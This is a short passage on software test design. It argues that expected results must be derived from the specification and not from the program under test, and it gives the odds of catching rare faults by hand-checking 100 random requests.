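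Including real users' requests in the final set doesn't help if that program also produces the results counted as correct. Someone has to work out those results from the specification. Checking 100 randomly chosen requests by hand would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 3 per cent of requests, but only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that affects 0.1 per cent.
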